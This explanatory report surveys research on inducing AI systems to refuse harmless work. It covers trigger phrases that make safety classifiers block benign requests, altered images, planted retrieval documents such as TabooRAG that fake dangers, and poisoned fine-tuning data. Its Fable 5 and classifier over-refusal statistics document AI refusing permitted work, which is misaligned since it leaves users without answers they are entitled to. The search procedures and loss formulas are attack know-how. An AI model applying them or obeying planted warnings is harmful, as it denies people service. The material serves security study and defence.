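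File size may also have mattered for Hades, whose JavaScript file was well over 3 MB. Even if a scanner's model ignored the weapons text, it might have missed the malware because there was too much to read. The comparison with Cloudflare's large scripts is rough, because those scripts hid a few malicious lines among ordinary library code, while the Hades file was heavily scrambled, which many scanners treat as suspicious in itself. ESET mentions another npm package whose author relied on volume alone, repeating a stock chatbot phrase tens of thousands of times to fill a model's context window.

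### Who is at fault?

Some security specialists blame the companies that build broad refusals into their models. A Cisco Talos newsletter from August 2026 argues that badly designed guardrails take away one of defenders' main advantages, which is that they only need to notice an attack once, while the attacker has to stay hidden at every step. If the defenders' AI agents refuse partway through an investigation, a person has to take over, and the attacker may finish in the meantime. The newsletter recommends that security teams set their own limits on their AI tools and lift particular safeguards for authorised work, instead of accepting a provider's rules.

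In a companion article, Cisco Talos calls the work that defenders lose to restrictive models a "safety penalty". Defenders lose some of this work even when no attacker is involved. Talos compared 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings for security work and found that higher reasoning settings sometimes led to weaker or blocked responses.

ESET puts the responsibility on companies that rely too heavily on one model, and argues that no single language model should have the authority to declare code safe. Juraj Janosik, who heads its AI work, told Help Net Security that some older kinds of protection may be cheaper and more reliable than "trying to solve every problem with complex AI models". ESET sells layered protection of this kind, so it has a commercial interest here, but its advice doesn't depend on its own products.

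Fetterman also blames how companies build their scanners. He thinks attackers are right to expect AI tools in the analysis. In his view, defenders should keep those tools but make sure the model treats text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction. Talos has been on both sides of this dispute, since its newsletter blamed the safeguards in August before Fetterman, its researcher, blamed the scanners in October.

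A third view is that the fault lies in language models. Clive Robinson, a commenter on Schneier's blog, points out that a computer discards comments before it runs a program, while a language model processes the whole file. He argues that removing the comments first wouldn't solve the problem, because an attacker can put words into variable names, which the model processes as language even though the computer treats them only as labels.

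ESET has the better explanation of how malware would get through, since a refusal lets a file pass only if the scanner fails open and no other check catches the malware. But a second check doesn't remove the delay that worries the newsletter's author, because a person or another program still has to examine each file the model refused to process.

Neither Fetterman's rule nor Cohen's advice to mark the file off as data helps if a separate safety classifier blocks the answer. If the provider runs that classifier, the scanner's owner can't prevent the block by giving the model better instructions, which supports the newsletter's complaint about who controls the safeguards.

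Letting security teams relax those safeguards would only partly help, though. Talos's complaint is mainly about limits on cybersecurity work, where defenders have obvious reasons to ask for an exemption. The Hades and UAC-0099 attackers instead used text about weapons of mass destruction to trigger refusals. Even if a team had full permission to analyse malware, a question about a nuclear bomb could still stop its scanner, and a provider would be much more reluctant to switch off that filter for a customer.

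## Can one short phrase make a safety classifier block everything?

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues found phrases of about 30 characters that made Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier from 2024, block 97.4% of harmless requests. Their paper, first released in October 2024 and revised in April 2025, appears to be the first to treat the false positives of language-model safeguards as a way to deny people service. However, an attacker would have to get the phrase into other people's requests, and a similar attack blocked only 15.5% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

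The attackers behind Hades and the UAC-0099 script openly asked for help with weapons, in files that few people would read closely. Zhang and colleagues wanted to hide text in the prompt template, which its owner may well look at, so they needed a phrase short and obscure enough to escape notice.

### The goal and the loss

In this version of the attack, the safeguard *f* stays as it is and the attacker adds one fixed phrase, *a*, to the template. If *M* is a set of harmless requests, the phrase's success rate is

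S(*a*) = (1/|*M*|) Σ *f*(*m* ⊕ *a*), summed over every *m* in *M*,

because *f* returns 1 for each request it classifies as unsafe. A phrase with a success rate of 1 is a universal trigger, which blocks every harmless request in the set. The attacker has to choose it without knowing what users will ask. In a jailbreak, by contrast, the attacker normally writes the whole request.

An attacker could get a high success rate without any search, by adding an openly harmful request to the template. Anyone who opened the template would then see the problem. The search therefore looks for a phrase with a low loss, a score that combines the attacker's three aims:

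L(*a*) = (1/|*M*|) Σ CE(*f*(*m* ⊕ *a*), *t*) + *w*₁ · length(*a*)² + *w*₂ · sim(*a*, *a*₀).

Here *t* is the safeguard's reply when it blocks something, such as the word "unsafe" for Llama Guard. CE, the cross-entropy, is low when the safeguard gives that reply a high probability. The second term penalises long phrases, and the third penalises phrases similar in meaning to *a*₀, the openly harmful request the search starts from.

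Zhang and colleagues set *w*₁ to 0.0001 and *w*₂ to 0.1. This gives a 180-character phrase a length penalty of about 3.2 and a 30-character phrase one of 0.09. The penalty for resemblance is normally at most 0.1, because such similarity scores don't usually exceed 1. The search therefore favors shortening a long phrase much more strongly than making it sound innocent.

### How the search works

The search starts with the openly harmful request that is best at making the safeguard block harmless ones. In each round, it produces variants by replacing or deleting tokens. It chooses replacements using gradients, which indicate how changing each token would affect the probability of an "unsafe" verdict. Jailbreak researchers developed this technique to get models to comply with harmful requests.

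The search deletes the tokens that contributed least to the verdict, using the model's attention values as a rough measure. (The formula in the paper's appendix would delete the most important tokens first, which is probably a mistake.) The search then discards variants that block fewer than 60% of a small sample of harmless requests and keeps the remaining one with the lowest loss. The example in the paper runs for 50 rounds.

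The attack starts with a phrase that already works and makes it harder to spot. Triggers for Llama Guard 3 averaged 179 characters when Zhang and colleagues used the older jailbreak technique alone, and 40 characters when they used their own version.

Computing gradients requires the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text. Meta publishes Llama Guard's weights, but OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-4o's. For closed models, the researchers used a simpler search that randomly replaces, deletes and rearranges words and checks whether the model refuses. The replacement words came from a list of words that had often appeared in the gradient search, so this attack also relied on information from an open model.

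### What the phrases blocked

The harmless requests covered general questions, programming, mathematics, logical reasoning and reading comprehension. Zhang and colleagues tested the phrases on requests they had not used in the search, repeated each attack 20 times and averaged the results. They attacked three generations of Llama Guard and three chat models, counting a refusal by the chat model itself as a successful attack.

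The table gives the results for phrases meant to work on all five kinds of request, with no limits on vocabulary.

| Model | Did the attacker have the weights? | Phrase at the end | At the beginning | At a random place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1 | Yes | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Yes | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Yes | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna | Yes | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% |
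| Llama Guard 3 | No | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | No | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

The 97.4% figure comes from a further test in which the search could use only English words. The phrases were less ordinary than that suggests. One example printed in the paper is mostly nonsense but still names a violent crime, so a person who read the template would probably notice it. When Zhang and colleagues also banned a list of toxic words, the phrases grew to about 49 characters and still blocked 97.6% of requests. This result is better evidence that a classifier can react to text that contains no obviously forbidden word.

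One possible reason is that safety training links harmless wording to refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) describes how this happens in chat models. If a training example pairs a harmful request to create a video with a refusal, the model can learn to associate refusal with the harmless words too, such as "create a video" or "can you help me". In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they rejected were closer to such cues than the harmless requests they answered. The study looked at chat models, but a classifier that learns from labelled examples could learn the same kind of association.

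The phrase's position mattered a great deal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard became more vulnerable with each generation, but the first and third versions differed by only 2.5 percentage points when the phrase came at the end. Most of the difference between versions came from the other positions. A template suits the attacker because it usually puts its text in the same place every time, whereas someone who plants a phrase in a web page can't control where it will end up in the request.

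Longer requests were also harder to block. The tests covered requests from about 100 to 3,000 characters, and the attack worked best on the short ones, such as general questions under 300 characters. An agent that has read several files may send far more than 3,000 characters, so a short phrase might have less effect on it, but the experiment didn't test requests that long.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted the attack because it is a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem before it answers, but GPT-4o isn't usually classed as one. A simpler explanation is that a chat model can ignore a few meaningless words and answer the question, whereas a classifier only has to decide whether the text contains something unsafe. The attacker also had less information about GPT-4o, and the same limitation reduced the success rate on Llama Guard 3 from 98.8% to 85.1%. Phrases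 made for Llama Guard 3 did even worse on GPT-4o, with a success rate of 0.7%.

These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages can't be used to judge the safeguards that companies use in 2026. But anyone with a newer classifier's weights could run the same search on it.

### Who can change the template?

The experiments make the strong assumption that the attacker can already alter the template. Someone who can edit files on another person's computer can often steal data or install malware, so they have little reason to only block a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues reply that refusals are less noticeable than a program that stops working. This is plausible, since the user might blame an overcautious provider, but it only matters to an attacker who wants to disrupt the service and stay hidden.

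The paper's case study was AnythingLLM, a program for building applications on language models. In the example service, Llama 3 solved mathematics problems and Llama Guard 3 checked the requests. Almost every request failed when the template contained a trigger. A public database listed 46 vulnerabilities in AnythingLLM, most of which involved unauthorised access to files. The paper presents these vulnerabilities as a way to change the template but doesn't describe a break-in that used one.

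Changing the template on one computer blocks only one user, so an attacker who wants to block many needs text that many people's requests include. According to Zhang and colleagues, users often copy templates recommended in online articles, so a malicious template could spread that way. In a multi-agent system, one component may add a file's contents to every request, so whoever controls that file can insert a trigger without changing the template.

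An attacker could spread the phrase even more efficiently through a popular plug-in. Suppose 5,000 people use a plug-in that adds writing instructions to their requests, and an attacker takes over its next update. The update would put the phrase into all of their requests, in a position the attacker chose. If 2,000 of them used services whose classifiers reacted to the phrase, they would lose those services, and the other 3,000 might notice nothing.

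The classifier must also receive the added text. If a deployer checks only the user's own words, before they are put into the template, a phrase in the template won't trigger a block. Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including the assistant's memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. Memory would be especially useful to an attacker because it can carry over between conversations, so the trigger might still be present when a user starts a new one.

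### Harmless pictures that classifiers block

Nobody appears to have published a test of such phrases on the main commercial classifiers of 2026. The closest recent experiment uses pictures and doesn't require the attacker to change a template. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered harmless photographs so that classifiers for images and text would block any request that included them. The attacker would post the pictures on social media or in a public collection, and people would download them to use in their own requests.

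The attacker again doesn't know what the user will ask, so Shi and colleagues changed what the classifier detects in the picture itself. They collected images that break safety rules and adjusted the harmless picture until its internal representation resembled those of the whole collection. Matching a single forbidden image would have worked less well, because the altered picture would have picked up details specific to that image. A second term in their loss directly rewarded the "unsafe" verdict, as in the search for phrases.

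Shi and colleagues tested four classifiers with openly available weights, using 100 pictures from each of two collections and ten realistic requests for each picture. When they changed each colour value by up to 16 steps out of 255, the classifiers blocked between 75.6% and 85.9% of the requests. With half that change, the classifiers still blocked between 70.4% and 80.6%. An attacker could also choose which violation the classifier reported. When the researchers aimed for the violent crime category, Llama Guard 3 Vision reported a harmless picture as a violent crime in about 80% of cases.

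They describe the changes as imperceptible, though their own measure of visible distortion rose from 0.21 to 0.31 with the larger change. The attack also requires the classifier's weights, and pictures made for one of the four classifiers almost never worked on another. The attack is therefore a realistic danger for services that use a known open classifier, but much less of one where the provider keeps its classifier private.

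### How often do classifiers block harmless requests anyway?

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first Constitutional Classifiers raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The newer system refused 0.05% of requests, or about one in 2,000, during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), calls this the refusal rate on production traffic, so it could include some correct refusals.

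The newer system works in two stages. A low-compute check of Claude's internal activity screens every exchange, and a stronger classifier examines those that look suspicious. A false alarm in the first stage causes a refusal only if the second stage also flags the exchange, so an attacker would need a phrase that sets off both. Anthropic says that internal activity is harder to manipulate than a model's output, but its tests concern people trying to avoid detection, and triggering detection on purpose may be easier.

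Averages like these also hide large differences between subjects. The first classifiers blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Larger classifiers wrongly blocked fewer of these questions.

Anthropic deliberately accepted more false positives for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set its cybersecurity classifiers to block requests it knew were probably harmless, with a wider "safety margin" than for any earlier model. At launch, almost all biology queries were blocked. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* gives Anthropic's estimate that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger a switch to another model. This figure can't be compared with the 0.05%, because one session may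 contain many requests and some switches would be justified.

Scientific users would have triggered the safeguards more often than that. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's safeguards cut its accuracy from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent tests on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Developers complained too. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the safeguards (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

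In August, Anthropic released an update that cut biology-related switches by about 85% in its own tests, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In September, the company promised users of its coding tool about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Neither announcement gives the rate before or after, so the number of harmless requests that Fable 5.1 still blocks is unknown. Anthropic's system card for the model says only that its safeguards trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5.

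Outside researchers have measured other safeguards. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), Zhang, Guan and colleagues, who are not the group that searched for phrases, tested two open classifiers on ordinary harmless requests and on harmless requests that sound alarming. They report how much more often each classifier blocked harmful requests than harmless ones, so readers can calculate the false-positive rates by subtraction. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 classifiers, and *BioFirewall* (2026) measures how often Claude models decline to assess harmless biological sequences.

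| Safeguard | Harmless material | Share blocked or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Ordinary requests | About 1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Alarming-sounding requests | About 10% |
| WildGuard | Ordinary requests | About 13% |
| WildGuard | Alarming-sounding requests | About 78% |
| PolyGuard-8B | Prompts in *TRACE* | 9.11% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Biological sequences | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Biological sequences | 37.6% |

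In *TRACE*, PolyGuard-8B was among the better-balanced classifiers, while Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma models blocked harmless material far more often than they missed harmful material. Classifiers can't be ranked across the different tests because each test used its own material.

A classifier that rarely blocks harmless requests in ordinary use can still be vulnerable to a deliberate attack. Llama Guard 3 blocked only about 1% of ordinary harmless requests, but more than 97% with the right phrase. The two experiments used different requests, but that difference can't explain such a large gap. The ordinary rate is measured on text people happen to send, whereas an attacker searches for the rare text that the classifier gets wrong. Anthropic's 0.05% rate therefore means that its classifiers block few harmless requests in normal use, but it doesn't show how they would respond to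 a search like this one.

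## Can one planted document make assistants refuse a question?

One planted document can make assistants that run on different models refuse the question the attacker wrote it for, but it usually doesn't affect other questions. In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question in the collections that their test assistants searched. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then stopped answering between 68.5% and 94.5% of the questions it had answered before, depending on the question set.

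The search for short phrases in the last section assumed that the attacker could change someone's prompt template. Here the attacker doesn't need that access, because the service fetches the attacker's text itself. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the service searches a collection of documents for ones relevant to the user's question and gives them to the model with the question. This lets the model use recent or private information and reduces how often it makes up facts.

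The search usually uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The service converts the question the same way, picks the *k* documents closest to it (often five) and tells the language model to answer from them. Some document collections include web pages, forum posts or customer reviews, so an outsider can add a document.

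### Two conditions for a block

For an attack to work, the service must retrieve the attacker's text, called a blocking document, and the model must then refuse. Li and colleagues write this condition for a question *q* as

*d* ∈ *R*(*q*, *K*′; *k*) and *G*(*q*, *D*) ∈ *Y*.

*K*′ is the collection after the attacker adds the document *d*. *R* returns *D*, the set of the *k* most relevant documents. *G* is the model's reply, and *Y* contains every reply that counts as a refusal.

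Getting the planted document retrieved is fairly easy if the attacker can guess the question. Retrieval systems look for text that resembles the question, so the attacker can copy the question to the top of the document. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) did this in *Machine Against the RAG*, and their test systems retrieved over 97% of these documents.

Causing the refusal is harder, because the model also receives documents that the attacker didn't write. If the service retrieves five documents, the other four may well contain the answer.

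### Gibberish, harmful requests and false warnings

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov called their attack jamming. They put 50 tokens, all exclamation marks at first, below the copied question. In each round, their search chose one position at random, tried 32 replacement tokens there and ran every version through the target system. It kept the version that produced the reply closest in meaning to a chosen refusal. The attacker doesn't need to know which model the system uses, but has to keep editing the document and repeating the question. The search averaged 160 rounds, or about 5,000 questions to the system, per document.

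Across six small and medium-sized open models, jamming blocked between 28% and 73% of the questions. However, the documents it produced were gibberish that a simple filter could find. Their average perplexity (how badly a language model predicts a text) was 291, compared with 16 for ordinary documents. They also worked poorly on models other than the one used in the search. Stronger models seem better at ignoring such text. When Li and colleagues ran the search directly against GPT-5.2, the attack blocked only about 20% to 25% of questions.

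Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Hoist with His Own Petard*, replaced the gibberish with an openly harmful request. Their attack, MutedRAG, follows the copied question with an instruction to forget what came before and help with something like making a bomb. The attacker needs no search and no access to the model. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one document, MutedRAG blocked 97% of answers from Llama 2's smallest version and 79% from GPT-4. On two other question sets, it blocked about a quarter of GPT-4's answers.

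One planted document rarely makes newer models refuse a question. Li and colleagues measured success rates of 2.0% to 5.6% on GPT-5.2, although the system retrieved the document for at least 82% of the questions. They think newer models are better at distinguishing the user's request from instructions in a retrieved document.

This result is also relevant to the malware in which attackers hid requests for help with weapons. A recent model may ignore such a request and carry on with its task, but a separate safety classifier could still react to it. Li and colleagues tested nine models, none of them Claude or Gemini, and ran six on their own hardware, apparently without a provider's classifiers.

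WDoS, an attack from the 2025 benchmark SafeRAG, uses a false safety warning about the question. According to Li and colleagues, the warning describes the retrieved material as distorted and includes an instruction to refuse. Newer models still follow that instruction. On the HotpotQA dataset, WDoS blocked 82% to 99% of answers across all nine models. It was much less effective on the other two datasets, mainly because the systems often failed to retrieve the warning.

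Software that looks for planted instructions can recognise WDoS because the attack contains an explicit instruction. Li and colleagues repeated their tests using Prompt-Guard, a small classifier from Meta, to check each new document before it entered the collection. The success rate of WDoS fell to between 0% and about 10%.

The table gives the share of GPT-5.2's answers that each attack blocked, first without this filter and then with it. NQ (Natural Questions) uses text from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO uses web pages collected by the search engine Bing.

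| Attack | NQ | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | 21.5%, then 5.0% | 19.5%, then 4.6% | 25.2%, then 6.5% |
| MutedRAG | 5.6%, then 0.0% | 2.0%, then 2.0% | 4.6%, then 3.1% |
| WDoS | 25.0%, then 0.0% | 8.5%, then 1.3% | 87.7%, then 0.0% |
| TabooRAG | 76.3%, then 73.1% | 68.5%, then 67.8% | 94.5%, then 76.0% |

### How TabooRAG makes an answer look dangerous

Li and colleagues released TabooRAG in March 2026 and later revised the paper. Their planted documents present answering a harmless question as dangerous, discriminatory or unlawful. The documents contain no gibberish and no instructions to the model.

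For example, one question asks who wrote a well-known pop song. The document planted for it describes a made-up harassment campaign against the songwriter and a made-up official warning against repeating the name. After reading the document, the model declined to name the songwriter and cited safety concerns.

Another language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiments, writes the document and tests it on a substitute system that the attacker controls, so the attacker never contacts the target system. The model first invents four competing documents, two of which contain an answer to the question. It then writes a blocking document of about 100 words in the style of an encyclopedia, news report or legal notice, with the question reworded at the start of each paragraph. Invented files, events and recent dates make the danger more believable.

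The substitute system checks whether the document ranks among the top three. If it does, a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, tries to answer the question from all five documents. If DeepSeek answers, the writing model gets feedback on what went wrong and tries again, for at most two rounds of 20 attempts.

The writing model succeeds much faster when it has a list of strategies that have already worked, because it can reuse the approach from a similar earlier question. The list cut the average number of attempts from 18.8 to 7.3 and raised the success rate on GPT-5.2 from 46.3% to 76.3% for the NQ questions. Each document took about nine calls to a language model, compared with 3,913 for jamming.

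The writing model's own safeguards did little to prevent this, perhaps because Li and colleagues' prompt presents the work as defensive research and the harmless question as a dangerous one in disguise. By contrast, GPT-4 sometimes declined when Shafran and colleagues asked it for a document that would cause a safety refusal.

Li and colleagues tested TabooRAG on nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using 200 questions from each of the three sets. With the Prompt-Guard filter in place, TabooRAG blocked an average of 62.1% of answers across the 27 combinations of model and question set. The best competing attack for each combination blocked an average of 37.1%.

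That comparison makes the older blocking attacks look stronger than they were. The best competitor was always PoisonedRAG or AuthChain, which were designed to produce false answers and which Li and colleagues adapted to produce refusals. Jamming, one of the older blocking attacks, averaged only 7.2% after filtering. PoisonedRAG also had five documents per question to TabooRAG's one.

The percentages leave out questions that a model couldn't answer even before the attack. This is reasonable, since an attacker gains nothing by blocking them, but it makes the HotpotQA result look more damaging than it was. Judging by the retrieval figures, GPT-5.2 could originally answer only about 65 of the 200 HotpotQA questions, compared with 108 for NQ and 153 for MS-MARCO. So although TabooRAG's success rate was highest on HotpotQA, it removed the fewest answers there, about 61, compared with about 82 on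 NQ and 105 on MS-MARCO.

GPT-5.2 classified 508 of the 600 questions as far from any dangerous subject. The other 92 were harmless but touched on sensitive matters, often health.

### Does safety training cause the refusals?

Li and colleagues argue that TabooRAG works because developers train different models to refuse similar kinds of content, which they call alignment homogeneity. Their success rate alone can't establish this explanation, because it counts every reply that leaves the question unanswered, including the "I don't know" that the test prompt told models to give if they couldn't find the answer in the documents. People checked 17,300 of the automatic judgements and found error rates below 1%, but those judgements cover only whether the model answered, not why it declined.

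Li and colleagues tested whether the blocking document works by displacing a useful one, leaving the model without the answer. On NQ, they added every document known to contain the answer. TabooRAG's success rate on GPT-5.2 hardly changed, at 77.8%, while PoisonedRAG's fell from 42.8% to 3.7%. This is strong evidence that TabooRAG makes models withhold answers they have been given.

A model that replied "I don't know" may have withheld the answer for a reason other than safety. To test this, Li and colleagues took 212 such cases and removed the line of the prompt that suggested this reply. The model then refused explicitly in 206 of them (97.2%). The researchers conclude that most of the original replies were safety refusals in different words.

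The test is weaker evidence for this conclusion than the percentage suggests. Li and colleagues don't name the model or explain how they distinguished a safety refusal from a statement that the documents gave no reliable answer. They also didn't test whether removing the line changed the model's replies to ordinary questions it couldn't answer. If those replies had also become explicit refusals, the result would be little evidence about safety.

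The number of cases suggests that this matters a good deal. TabooRAG blocked about 248 of GPT-5.2's answers in total. If the 212 cases came from GPT-5.2, which is the target in most of the paper's additional tests, about 85% of the successful attacks on it produced "I don't know" rather than an open refusal.

Li and colleagues also examined the internal activity of five open models. They used an existing set of harmless and harmful instructions to find how each model's activity differs between refusing and complying, then used another 300 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones to set the boundary between a harmless side and a refusal side. A TabooRAG document in the prompt moved the activity towards the refusal side in all five models. MutedRAG contains an openly harmful request, yet it moved the activity towards the harmless side in the more capable models, so the shift towards refusal isn't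 just a reaction to alarming words.

This is the best evidence that safety training is involved, but it is still a correlation, because Li and colleagues didn't suppress the activity to see whether the answers came back. WDoS blocked nearly all HotpotQA answers on some of these models even though their activity stayed closer to the harmless side, so a model can evidently withhold an answer without this internal sign of a safety refusal.

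The model may have refused because it was following what looked like a rule. The WDoS warning contains an instruction, and some TabooRAG documents come close to containing one. An invented official caution against repeating a name isn't addressed to the model, but a model that respects legal restrictions might treat it much like an order. A careful human researcher might do the same, at least until someone checked whether the caution existed.

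If safety training were the main cause, stressing safety in the assistant's prompt should make TabooRAG more effective. It did on four of the nine models, including Llama 3, where the success rate rose from 61.6% to 81.0%. The rate fell on the other five, though only slightly on DeepSeek-V3.2.

The same documents also tended to succeed or fail on many models. Li and colleagues found that, across 330 retrieved documents, one pattern common to all nine models accounted for 36.6% of the variation in results. Similar safety training would explain this, but so would some documents being more convincing than others.

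Earlier evidence that safer models are easier to jam is weaker. Shafran and colleagues found that the model with the best safety scores on one benchmark was also the easiest to jam, but they compared only three models. Jamming also worked about equally well whether they aimed for a safety refusal or a reply that there was too little information to answer.

Safety training is probably part of the reason TabooRAG works, but how much it contributes is unknown. Li and colleagues could have tested this more directly by comparing versions of one model with and without safety training. The answer matters to developers, because making a model less ready to refuse wouldn't help much if the main problem is that it treats false documents as true.

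### Fluent answers with no information

Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues describe an attack called DEJA in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (April 2026). It makes the model write a fluent reply on the right subject that never settles the question, which they call a soft failure. This isn't strictly an induced refusal, but the user still gets no answer and, without a refusal, may not realize that something has gone wrong.

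One example is a question about the origin of the song "Hotel California". Under attack, the assistant discusses the song and then says it can't commit to an answer because the sources conflict, but the attacker invented that conflict.

A DEJA document begins with the question. Next comes a passage of related words, which helps the system retrieve the document and leads into the final part, which makes the answer seem uncertain. Without that transition, the model might treat the final part as unreliable or refuse outright. A language model writes several versions of the final part, and the attacker tries each one on the target system.

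A second model then scores the system's replies for how well they resolve the question, how specific their facts are and how much new information they contain. The search looks for replies with a low score, but not the lowest possible:

*F* = 1 / (*D*(*u*) + *ε*).

*F* is the rating of a version, *u* is the usefulness score of the reply it produced, and *D*(*u*) is the distance between that score and the target. The constant *ε* prevents division by zero. The search multiplies the distance by a penalty if the reply is too useful. A flat refusal also misses the target because its score is too low. The language model then combines and rewrites the best versions for the next round.

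Zhang and colleagues report that DEJA produced soft failures in more than 79% of cases and outright failures in fewer than 15%. They tested it on 100 questions from each of three sets, one of them about personal finance. Most of the target models were older open ones, such as Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, so the figures are a poor guide to current assistants. Unlike TabooRAG, DEJA also requires the attacker to question the target system repeatedly.

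Soft failures are harder to notice than refusals. A user who receives a vague answer will probably assume that the sources are poor. An operator who counts refusal codes, or searches replies for phrases such as "I can't help", will find nothing unusual. The document is ordinary prose, so a filter for gibberish won't catch it either.

The harm may also last longer than that of a refusal, because a user who reads that experts disagree may believe it and stop looking, whereas a refused user can ask elsewhere. In this respect DEJA resembles an attack that spreads false information. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to safety training that teaches models to hedge when they are uncertain. However, hedging is also correct when sources really do conflict, so the model's mistake is treating the planted document as reliable.

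### How far one document reaches

These attacks are narrow. Shafran and colleagues found no cases where their systems retrieved a blocking document for any question other than the one it targeted. Jamming blocked at most 16% of answers to reworded questions. TabooRAG worked better on reworded questions in two of its three sets. Shafran and colleagues left open whether one document could block a whole class of questions.

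In Suo and colleagues' MutedRAG attack, an attacker who knows the service's embedding model can group similar questions and write one document for each group. This needs fewer documents but blocks fewer answers. On MS-MARCO, the share of Llama 2 answers blocked fell from 58% with one document per question to 34% with one per group.

They also report that they could block 60% of answers by adding new texts equal to between 0.015% and 0.112% of the collection. These shares are small because the collections are large. For NQ, 0.112% of 2.7 million documents is about 3,000, or one for each question they attacked.

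Writing 3,000 documents with TabooRAG would be easy, taking about 52 million tokens at about 17,000 per document. Getting them all into a collection without anyone noticing would be harder.

Someone who wants to hide a particular fact only needs the assistant to refuse questions about it. Shafran and colleagues give the examples of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of automated summaries and a person with a criminal record who doesn't want an assistant to mention it. Both can predict roughly what people will ask.

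A document planted in a public source can make many services refuse the same question. Suo and colleagues name Wikipedia edits, blog posts and malicious websites as ways to plant one. Suppose 300 assistants search the same public encyclopedia, and an attacker adds a false warning to its article on a common medicine. Users of all 300 might be unable to get an answer about the medicine's side effects until an editor removes the warning. The assistants would still answer other questions, so their operators might not notice for some time.

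The assistants in this example could run on different models, because Li and colleagues found that TabooRAG documents often work on models the attacker never tested. But the assistants would need to retrieve the same text, and the experiments don't show how often that would happen on the open web, because Li and colleagues added their documents directly to fixed collections. A real attacker would have to get a page past a website's editors and then get a search engine to rank it highly, which may depend on more than the page's similarity to the question.

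## Can poisoned training data build refusals into a model?

Poisoned training data can build refusals into a model in experiments. Zhang and colleagues made a copy of GPT-3.5 refuse 57.4% of harmless requests by training it further on ten examples. Nobody appears to have shown that an outsider could do this to a commercial model that many companies share, but studies of other poisoned behaviors suggest it may be possible.

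In data poisoning, the attacker adds examples to a model's training data so that the developer's own training makes the model refuse. Every service that runs the trained model then has the same fault. The attacks in the earlier sections leave the model unchanged and use text that already triggers its safeguards.

Poisoning can cause general over-refusal, in which the model declines many ordinary requests, or create a backdoor, which makes the model decline only when a chosen word or phrase appears. A developer would quickly notice a model that refused half of all requests. A backdoor is much harder to notice, but it does nothing until that word or phrase reaches the model.

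### Spam filters

People studied this kind of attack on spam filters long before today's chatbots. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam a filter learned from. Afterwards, a larger share of the messages the filter marked as spam were legitimate.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made a popular filter called SpamBayes unusable by controlling 1% of its training messages. SpamBayes gives each word *w* a score based on how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail:

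P(*w*) = *N*ₗ *N*ₛ(*w*) / [ *N*ₗ *N*ₛ(*w*) + *N*ₛ *N*ₗ(*w*) ].

*N*ₛ and *N*ₗ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and *N*ₛ(*w*) and *N*ₗ(*w*) are the numbers that contain the word *w*. A score near 1 means the word is typical of spam.

The attacker sends e-mails that contain an entire dictionary. The owner correctly labels them as spam, and the filter learns to associate ordinary words with spam. Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and the word "scaffolding" appears in five legitimate messages and no spam. Its spam score is 0. After 101 dictionary e-mails, the score is about 0.95, and a builder's next quotation may go to the spam folder.

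With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000, most users would have gained nothing by keeping the filter. The 1% figure understates the attack's size because the messages were so long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the others combined.

Nelson and colleagues also tried to block particular messages, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words the bid is likely to use. Guessing 30% of the words correctly was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targeted messages.

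### Teaching a chatbot to refuse

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and an attacker could poison the data at any of them. Pre-training comes first and uses a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning then uses a far smaller set of example requests and answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Many developers add preference training, in which the model learns which of two answers people prefer.

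Fine-tuning is the easiest stage to study because it needs little data. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to explain why it could not answer each of a set of harmless questions. They then used these excuses to replace between 1% and 10% of the normal answers in a set of 52,000 training examples.

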